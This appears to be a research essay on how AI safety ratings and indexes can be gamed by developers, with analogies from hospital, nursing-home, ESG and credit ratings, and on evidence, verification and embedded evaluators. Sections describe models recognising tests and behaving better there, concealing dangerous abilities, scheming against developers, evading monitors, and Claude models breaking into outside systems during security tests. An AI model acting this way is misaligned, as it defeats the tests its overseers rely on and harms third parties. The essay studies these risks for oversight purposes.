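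Even so, the rule benefited residents. *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards* (2022) compared homes at risk of the penalty with others and found that the rule increased staffing and compliance with the eight-hour requirement. It also found that having a registered nurse on site every day improved several aspects of care. CMS then tightened the limit to four days, and KFF Health News' *Short-Staffed Nursing Homes See Drop In Medicare Ratings* reports that 1,638 homes dropped to one star in a single update, most of them because they had gone days without a nurse. The rule did more good than harm because hiring a nurse was the cheapest way to meet it, and because CMS could check payrolls to see whether homes had done so.

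AI developers face far less pressure than English hospital managers, and no AI executive is known to have lost a job over a safety grade. Developers would also find it hard to tailor their work to the Future of Life Institute's grades, because seven experts set them without fixed weights. The Transparency Index is easier to target because each of its 100 points has a published condition.

The timing problem is milder for released AI models. A nursing home can send extra staff home after an inspection, but anyone with access to a released model can test it at any time. Raters can't do this for models that a developer uses only internally, or for the care the developer takes between releases.

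AI developers, however, have many more unmeasured tasks than hospitals do. When an English hospital neglected follow-up appointments, its patients could eventually complain. If a developer moved engineers from protecting model weights, which the Institute doesn't rate, to writing model cards, outsiders might learn of it only after a theft.

### Choosing patients and changing categories

A surgeon can lower the death rate among their patients by refusing the sickest ones, without operating any better. In the early 1990s New York began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania followed. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases wouldn't look bad. But the adjustment gave hospitals a reason to record every illness they could find. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*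 (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Patients' health can't have changed that much so quickly. Some hospitals may have exaggerated, while others may just have started to record illnesses they used to leave out.

Researchers still disagree about how many patients surgeons turned away. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly* (Peterson et al., 1998) found no evidence that older patients had lost access. Fewer New Yorkers left the state for bypass surgery, and heart attack patients became more likely to receive it. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationwide.

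*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards, surgeons there operated on healthier patients than before, compared with the trend in other states. Sicker patients had worse results and higher costs.

The studies differ mainly in whom they counted. A fall in deaths after surgery could come from better surgery or from healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues also followed heart attack patients whether or not they had an operation, so patients whom surgeons had refused stayed in the data. This makes their study the better test of selection, although it covers only the first few years, before hospitals had much time to improve. The rise in operations after heart attacks also seems inconsistent with a general refusal to operate, but surgeons may well have done more operations overall while avoiding the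 riskiest patients.

Nursing homes also select their patients temporarily. Chen and Dillender found that homes cut admissions by up to 9% around inspections. Temporary discharges, in which a resident leaves and returns within two weeks, rose by up to 4%, and most of those residents spent the time in hospital. These changes left more staff for each remaining resident. Some law schools used a milder form of selection. U.S. News at first counted the test scores of full-time students only, so these schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. U.S. News removed this loophole by counting part-time students as well.

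Institutions can reclassify spending as well as people. Spending per student made up a tenth of the U.S. News score, and Columbia told the government that it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in a year, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its own financial statements listed $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, and a separate $1.2 billion for patient care. The government report had no item for patient care, yet total spending was the same in both documents. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had counted much of the cost of treating patients as instruction. Accounting rules differ between such reports, so the evidence is less clear-cut than it is for class sizes, but New York University kept patient care separate from instruction.

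A rating's definitions can flatter a university that reports accurate data and follows the rules, as Columbia's graduation rate shows. U.S. News left out students who had transferred from other colleges, who made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates. Columbia's six-year graduation rate was 96% without these students, which put it sixth. Including them would have lowered the rate to 92% and put Columbia 26th. The definition also gave universities little reason to worry about how transfer students were doing.

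Developers have some of the same freedom. A company could document its flagship model thoroughly for the Transparency Index and neglect its other models. A developer might also call a powerful new model an update or a preview, if its safety framework requires full testing only for new models. A developer also helps judge how dangerous its own model is, and it gains by describing the model as less capable, because its framework then requires fewer precautions. In surgery, hospitals had the opposite incentive, because the formula expected more deaths when they recorded patients as sicker.

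Reclassification is likely to be easier to spot in AI than it was in heart surgery, except in models that are never released. A hospital treats thousands of patients, and no outsider could review each diagnosis. A developer releases only a handful of important models a year, so a rater can examine each one and ask why the developer classified it as it did. Customers and rivals also see these releases and have good reason to work out what the models can do.

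### Words in place of performance

The closest parallel to a safety framework is a company's environmental policy. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) tested whether the environmental ratings of KLD, one of the agencies in *Aggregate Confusion*, predicted what companies did later. KLD listed each company's "concerns", which recorded past conduct such as large emissions or fines, and its "strengths", which were signs of good intentions, such as programmes to prevent pollution. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules, but the strengths predicted neither.

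Companies can also report selectively without saying anything false. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, studied American electricity companies that had joined a voluntary government register of greenhouse gas reductions, which let them report on individual projects and leave out the rest of the business. As a group, the companies that joined reported reductions while their total emissions rose, whereas those that stayed out lowered theirs. The register did not rate companies, but a rater who gave marks for reported reductions would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

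Some companies got higher ESG ratings after selling polluting factories, which went on polluting as much as before. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) follows factories that companies sold when under environmental pressure. The buyers faced less pressure and often already did business with the seller. After the sales, the sellers also talked more about sustainability.

Yet a bad rating can lead to real improvement. KLD began rating many more companies in the early 2000s, and *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion to examine how companies responded to their first rating. Those with poor environmental ratings later improved their toxic emissions record more than companies with better ratings or none. The effect came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those that still had cheap improvements to make. Companies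 with poor records may have had the most room to improve anyway, but the comparison with unrated companies makes that less likely to explain the whole difference.

Chen and Dillender looked at 14 kinds of formal citation that nursing home inspectors issue for poor care. Some led to improvements that began within a few months and lasted. Citations with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. It seems to help if the organisation knows exactly what it did wrong and can afford to fix it.

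Of these methods, offering words in place of performance is the easiest for AI developers to use. SaferAI gives a company marks for firmer wording as soon as it is published, but the wording requires little of the company until someone asks it to act. Chatterji and colleagues could test KLD's ratings because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to a public register. No public register records how often AI developers skip tests or overrule their safety staff, so nobody can yet run the same study on safety frameworks.

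SaferAI scored only twelve frameworks, so one person could read them all and keep a list of promises that outsiders can check. The list would include promises to publish test results with each model, like the one xAI broke, but not promises to keep the risk of a catastrophe below some limit, because only the developer knows its estimates of that risk.

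## How AI developers respond to being rated

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a safety rating on what an AI developer does. Chatterji and Toffel could compare newly rated companies with unrated ones, but only a dozen or so companies build leading AI models, and most of them already have several ratings. The evidence is therefore mostly about what developers did after a rating came out, some of which they might have done anyway.

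New laws make the effect of ratings harder to identify. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 AI Safety Index, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a procedure for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 uses the same words to define the reports it protects. The law is a more likely cause of Meta's procedure than the Index, although both may have contributed.

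The effects of government testing are easier to trace than those of ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers dealt with them before release. The tester can identify the problem and the company can show how it was fixed, whereas it is much harder to connect a C for governance to anything a company later does.

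### More disclosure, from fewer companies

The Transparency Index almost certainly caused the new disclosures of 2024, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company, because companies made these disclosures in reports written for the index. It is less clear whether the disclosures made anyone safer. According to Wan and colleagues, the new information was mostly about the human labour behind training data, the computing power used in training, and how companies enforce their rules for users. On labour, several companies simply explained that they used none for this purpose. Enforcement is more directly related to safety, but a company can describe its enforcement without improving it.

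Disclosures about security are more encouraging. Many developers had promised the White House that they would protect their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), cited by Wan and colleagues, found that by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't a strict before-and-after comparison.

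In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, and Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on effort. Some of that effort was clearly paperwork. After seeing their provisional scores, companies clarified or corrected their entries on an average of 18.9 indicators within about two months. They could find a document or reword an answer in that time, but could hardly build a testing programme. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to want such documentation.

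Such effort could still improve safety. For example, someone drafting an answer might discover that the company has no procedure for reporting misuse and persuade a manager to create one. It is unknown whether the internal processes that companies set up for the Index changed how anyone tested or released a model.

Six companies have been in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
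| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |

The three lowest scorers of 2023 had all gained at least ten points by 2025. This fits Chatterji and Toffel's finding that companies with poor ratings improve most, but these developers also had the most easy points left to gain, and the rubric had changed. Ranking first in this group in 2023 did not stop Meta from falling to last by 2025.

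Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. They base this on the mid-range scores of the five companies in the 2025 edition that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46.

The suggestion is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if none of them cared about rank. Large developers lose points because they guard the details of their data and computing, and regain some because they have the staff to write detailed usage policies. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the same middle group but don't belong to the Forum. Interviews with the people who decide what to disclose would help test the suggestion. Kogen used interviews and a rater's internal documents to study the 2018 edition of Ranking Digital Rights, an index of technology companies.

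Many companies decline to take part. The Transparency Index approached 23 companies in 2025 and received seven reports, half as many as the year before. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

Some companies considered the questions and declined to answer, but they got the same zero as a company that had ignored them. Google argued that its computing figures, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help people with bad intentions. Anthropic didn't write a report in 2025, but it discussed its scores with the team at length and called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators.

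### Credit for answering and signing

The AI Safety Index rewards participation, since answering its survey is one of the 37 indicators. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, and xAI did not for the first time since the first edition. Tegmark, the Institute's chair, told Axios that companies had little or no interest in taking part at first.

The survey gives reviewers information they would otherwise lack. Google has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy in the survey and scored 5.6 out of 10 for its quality, almost level with Anthropic's 5.7. The Institute gives no points where it has no information, so without those answers Google would probably have scored far lower. This is also a good argument against a separate indicator for answering the survey, which gives companies credit twice because their answers already raise their marks on the subjects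 they cover.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. This open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter, so it is grading companies partly on whether they support its own campaign.

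The Institute's defence is that endorsing a ban publicly commits people to restraint and puts safety ahead of the race between companies. A developer's willingness to stop is relevant to a rating that covers extreme risks. But a developer could oppose a ban and still test its models carefully, and a reader who disagrees with the ban may reasonably trust the rating less. Axios cautioned that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

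Signing also requires little of a company. Z.ai's chief executive is the only company leader the Institute lists as a signatory, yet Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only a few employees signed. If the ten information-sharing indicators count equally, each is worth at most about 0.07 points of the overall score. That hardly matters to Anthropic, but it is seven times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, which has no signatories. Nothing suggests that Z.ai's chief executive signed to raise the company's score.

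Z.ai and Mistral also signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, but neither has published the safety framework it promised. The Institute reports that companies without frameworks still got a little credit for signing commitments of this kind. Signing is some evidence of good intentions at first, but after two years without a framework, it is better evidence that the company broke its promise.

### Pledges that weaken after they are scored

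The 2026 Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause on its own if necessary with a promise to consider pausing, which depends partly on what its competitors do. It also turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", though Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-.

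Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic explained its decision at length. The general argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the world is no safer and the careful company loses its influence. Anthropic reasoned in an earlier version of its policy that it would add little to the risk if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage if their rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

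This reasoning may be right for one company but works badly when every company adopts it. If each developer may relax its precautions to match the least careful one, a single careless developer can lower the standard for all. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate.

Companies have also weakened promises without much explanation. xAI's February 2025 framework committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards and, in some cases, to notifying law enforcement immediately. The August version dropped the first commitment and said only that xAI "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision removed a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (for example, by doubling the 2020–2024 rate). It also replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered both companies' marks, so weaker commitments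 do lower its ratings, at least when someone rescores the new version.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. When the 173 commitments that companies added are included, just under half of the changes were weakenings. Google DeepMind's latest revision, however, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

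Companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. OpenAI turned a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access into an optional measure, but its 12-item list of changes didn't mention this. xAI published no account of its revisions. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may just be keener to describe new measures. AI models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it by hand, but other models that classified a sample found similar rates.

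Ratings could make companies reluctant to make firm promises. SaferAI rewards firm wording, so a company gains marks as soon as it makes a firm pledge. If it withdraws the pledge, it loses those marks and may also face headlines about a broken promise, which a vaguer company avoids. Suppose a pledge adds 5 points to a company's reputation and withdrawing it removes 20. A company that sees a 10% chance of withdrawing expects to lose 2 points, less than the 5 it gains, so it makes the pledge. One that sees a 40% chance expects to lose 8 and stays vague. The threat of criticism then discourages empty promises, but also ambitious ones that the company might have kept.

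There isn't enough evidence to tell whether ratings lead developers to promise less. Meta added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, after both SaferAI and the Institute had graded it, so ratings didn't stop it from promising more. Competition is a simpler explanation than ratings for the retreat from commitments to pause, since a company that pauses could lose its place in the market.

Companies can make firm promises more easily when they are unlikely to have to keep them. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the top-scoring company was not one of the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in capability. G42, for example, scored 90% for committing to yearly external audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies with less advanced models may face less pressure to carry out their written commitments.

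### Choosing which test results to publish

Developers can also raise their scores by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4.

Luck alone can make it worthwhile for a developer to test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 10 points above that version's true level. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the top version's lead may be genuine, but readers can't tell how much unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

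This is strong evidence that developers select which results to show when a ranking matters commercially, but it concerns general ability rather than safety. The Future of Life Institute uses the same leaderboard, now called Arena, only to help decide which companies to rate. The institute takes its safety benchmarks from outside groups, which limits a developer's choice of what to show.

Developers have much more choice over the tests they run themselves. In the 2025 Transparency Index, only four of the 13 companies evaluated a model's risks before release and published the results when it came out, and only IBM gave outsiders enough to repeat the evaluation. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities. A rater usually can't tell how many attempts a developer made before getting a good result.

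Developers may ignore some safety benchmarks, in which case they have no reason to game them but won't learn much from them either. The makers of safety benchmarks who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often didn't know whether anyone used their tests, and said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations.

### When a model recognises the test

A test can mislead even if the developer reports every result honestly, because the model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. The best model told them apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did. Models have become much more capable since, so they are probably better at it now.

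A developer may unintentionally train a model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour in exercises, many of which look like tests. Published tests, and discussions of them, can also end up in the training data. A model that learns to distinguish tests and similar exercises from ordinary use may behave well mainly when it recognises one.

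Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its test score is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%

Suppose model A can recognise tests and refuses more than 95% of harmful requests in them, while model B can't recognise tests and refuses 95% everywhere. A rater would rank A above B. But if A never mistakes ordinary use for a test, it complies with 10% of harmful requests from real users, which is twice B's rate. More tests of the same kind would make the rater more confident in the wrong ranking.

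A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested can also distort tests of dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced models might conceal what they can do. A developer could then report in good faith that its model can't help build a weapon, and apply lighter precautions than its framework is meant to require.

Standard public benchmarks are probably the easiest tests for a model to recognise, because their questions have been online for years. They also appeal to raters, who can apply them to every company in the same way. Raters could check whether a model behaves differently in tests by comparing its results with records of how it treats real users, but usually only the developer has those records.

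## Verification and the independence of the rater

The Future of Life Institute bases its AI Safety Index on published material and companies' survey answers, and has to assume that both are truthful. Outsiders can confirm only a few of the survey answers, such as OpenAI's list of the groups that had tested its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

A truthful company can also be mistaken. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. According to the ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. A rater who gave Anthropic credit for that classifier during those months would have been wrong.

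### Five levels of evidence

Raters can ask for stronger evidence than a company's word, at a price:

| Evidence | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Contradictions with other public records | Anything only the company can see | Almost none |
| Signed statement with legal liability | Claims that an executive won't risk signing | Honest mistakes and vague promises | Legal review, and more cautious wording |
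| Document inspection | Differences between public and internal accounts | Whatever staff never wrote down or the company held back | Weeks of an expert's time |
| Outside testing | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the model tested | How the company uses its models internally | Specialist staff, computing and early access |
| Resident assessor | Gaps between written procedures and daily work | Whatever the company puts off limits | Months of several specialists' time |

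METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked at several of these levels. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, drew on five passages that the company had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Outside assessments can include little independent testing. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, mostly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary. This assessment would get full marks on an indicator that only records whether outsiders tested the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*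 (2026) adds that testing a finished model comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, would benefit from the greater access it wants for evaluators, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Resident assessors take a lot of staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people into Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That is about half a staff-year for one question at one company. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators, and studying this one question at all nine would take nearly five staff-years.

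Independent review can help before the assessor has read anything, because preparing the material can expose gaps in a developer's own checks. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed by mistake, and that it contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

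The best evidence depends on the indicator, so the levels are not a strict ranking. Ten days of testing would not show who can stop a launch, but a signed statement or meeting minutes might. To find out whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy, the rater only needs to look for it.

### Giving more credit for stronger evidence

A rater could score each claim by how likely it is to be true. Let *C* be the mark a company would earn if its claim were true, *F* the mark if it were false, and *p* the probability that a claim with that kind of evidence is true. The expected mark is

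*pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose a company says that it monitors all internal use of its models, which would earn 80 points if true and 20 if false. If the rater considers unsupported claims of this kind 60% likely to be true, the company gets 56. If a resident assessor confirms the claim and the rater considers such findings 95% likely to be right, it gets 77. An honest company therefore gains 21 points by letting the assessor in, while a company whose claim is false can expect to drop from 56 to near 20 and so has good reason to refuse.

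Choosing *p* is difficult because nobody appears to have counted how often checks confirm developers' safety claims. Raters could start by tallying the results of the reviews that METR and others publish. Until they have that tally, the probabilities would be guesses, and raters would be clearer if they published the ordinary mark with a label for the strength of the evidence behind it.

Extra credit for access would also favour companies that assessors choose to visit. Assessors have few staff, so a small developer willing to be inspected might not find anyone willing to inspect it. A rater should at least distinguish a company that refused an inspection from one that was never offered it. The most useful design for comparing companies may be that of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which a single assessor studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same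 month. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models.

Some claims can't be verified at any level. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An assessor can verify that a company ran a test, but may know no more than the company does about what a good result proves. Raters should therefore ask for verification of facts about conduct, such as how many days a tester had or which internal uses a monitor covers.

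### Who has access in late 2026

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it can't veto the team's reports.

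OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced narrower agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside neural networks.

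An assessor's publication terms matter to a rater because they determine what the assessor's silence means. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or two staff-years. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

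Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. A rater would therefore learn nothing about them from the published results, and outsiders have no other way to test them.

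Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't already approved.

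The work still has some value despite these limits. Apollo Research has named the questions it will examine, including whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, so readers will know what its conclusions cover. But a rater shouldn't give the same credit to every company with a resident assessor. The score should depend on what the assessor can see, whom it can question, and who controls publication.

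### What METR found behind the public version

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how much even a modest inspection can add. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report, before METR had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

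The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, a rater using the public version would have marked Anthropic's monitoring too high. This error didn't affect the 2026 AI Safety Index, which stopped collecting evidence on June 3, but it could affect the next edition. Monitoring is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain. If reviewers count the four equally, an error of a whole letter grade on one of them would change a company's overall score by about 0.04. That wouldn't erase Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI, but the error would matter to anyone using the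 Index to find out which company monitors its models best.

Correcting only Anthropic's mark could make the comparison worse, though. Anthropic's monitoring looks weaker partly because the company let somebody inspect the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise inside the company. A rater who lowers marks for such findings but rates uninspected companies on public information alone would give every developer a reason to keep assessors out. One remedy is to assume that uninspected monitoring has about as many hidden faults as inspected monitoring until the company shows otherwise.

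A second review found a difference in tone between Anthropic's public and private accounts, but no hidden fault. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public sentence may well have been true, but a reader who saw only that sentence would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup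 was below two.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of a right to publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this would avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other work before METR had reached any conclusion on it. A rater who relies on such an assessment is trusting the assessor instead of the company. The assessor may deserve more trust, but it can't show the public why.

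Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't deserve that trust because it has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can revoke, and has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would usually have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is right about authority, since METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor. Bias is harder to judge. METR published serious criticisms of Anthropic while the company had the power to veto them, which suggests that the ties haven't silenced it, but outsiders can't know what it might have written without them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it future access.

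### What the law makes developers disclose

Legal duties can turn an ordinary company statement into one that is risky to fake. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most computationally demanding models, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in it
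- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the larger developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the larger group. The fine alone is unlikely to worry a leading developer, but a court's finding that it had lied about safety would be far more damaging.

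The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more detail but makes less of it public. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a framework, a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, and accounts of serious incidents. In many cases they must also arrange outside evaluation. They publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. Fines under the Act, including those for giving the regulator incorrect or misleading information, can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

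A rater can use both laws without new powers. It could give more weight to a statement in a document that SB 53 covers than to the same words in a blog post. It could also ask each company to confirm that its survey answers match what it has told regulators. Neither law helps much with vague claims, such as a company's statement that it "takes monitoring seriously", because a court could not find them false.

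### Raters with reasons to be wrong

Verified evidence is of little use if the rater has a reason to misreport it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which began in 2003, ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments sometimes changed laws to climb the ranking. The Bank suspended the report in 2020 after finding irregularities in its data, and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

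WilmerHale's 2021 report described pressure from senior leaders to improve China's position in the 2018 edition of Doing Business, while the World Bank was seeking support from member countries, including China, for a capital increase. Staff first tested changes to the method, such as including data from Hong Kong, then altered some of China's underlying data, which raised its rank from 85th to 78th. In the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it would replace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved economies. The investigators also noted that the Bank sold advice to governments it was ranking.

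The Bank published the findings in September 2021 and ended *Doing Business* the same day. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive and by then led the International Monetary Fund, denied wrongdoing. The Fund's board found that the evidence didn't conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in post.

The order in which the staff worked is a warning for AI raters, because a change of method can look like a technical improvement even if the rater chose it to suit somebody important.

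Credit rating agencies had a more direct conflict of interest. Until around 1970 they earned most of their money from investors, but then they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, reported that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given the top rating that year. Many investors and models were also wrong about house prices, so the failures alone don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings.

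*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides cleaner evidence. For a few years in the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where it had more to gain, such as those with higher expected fees.

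No AI safety rater is known to charge developers for a score. Raters could start charging, though, if governments or large customers required a minimum grade and raters needed money to inspect every company that wanted to be graded.

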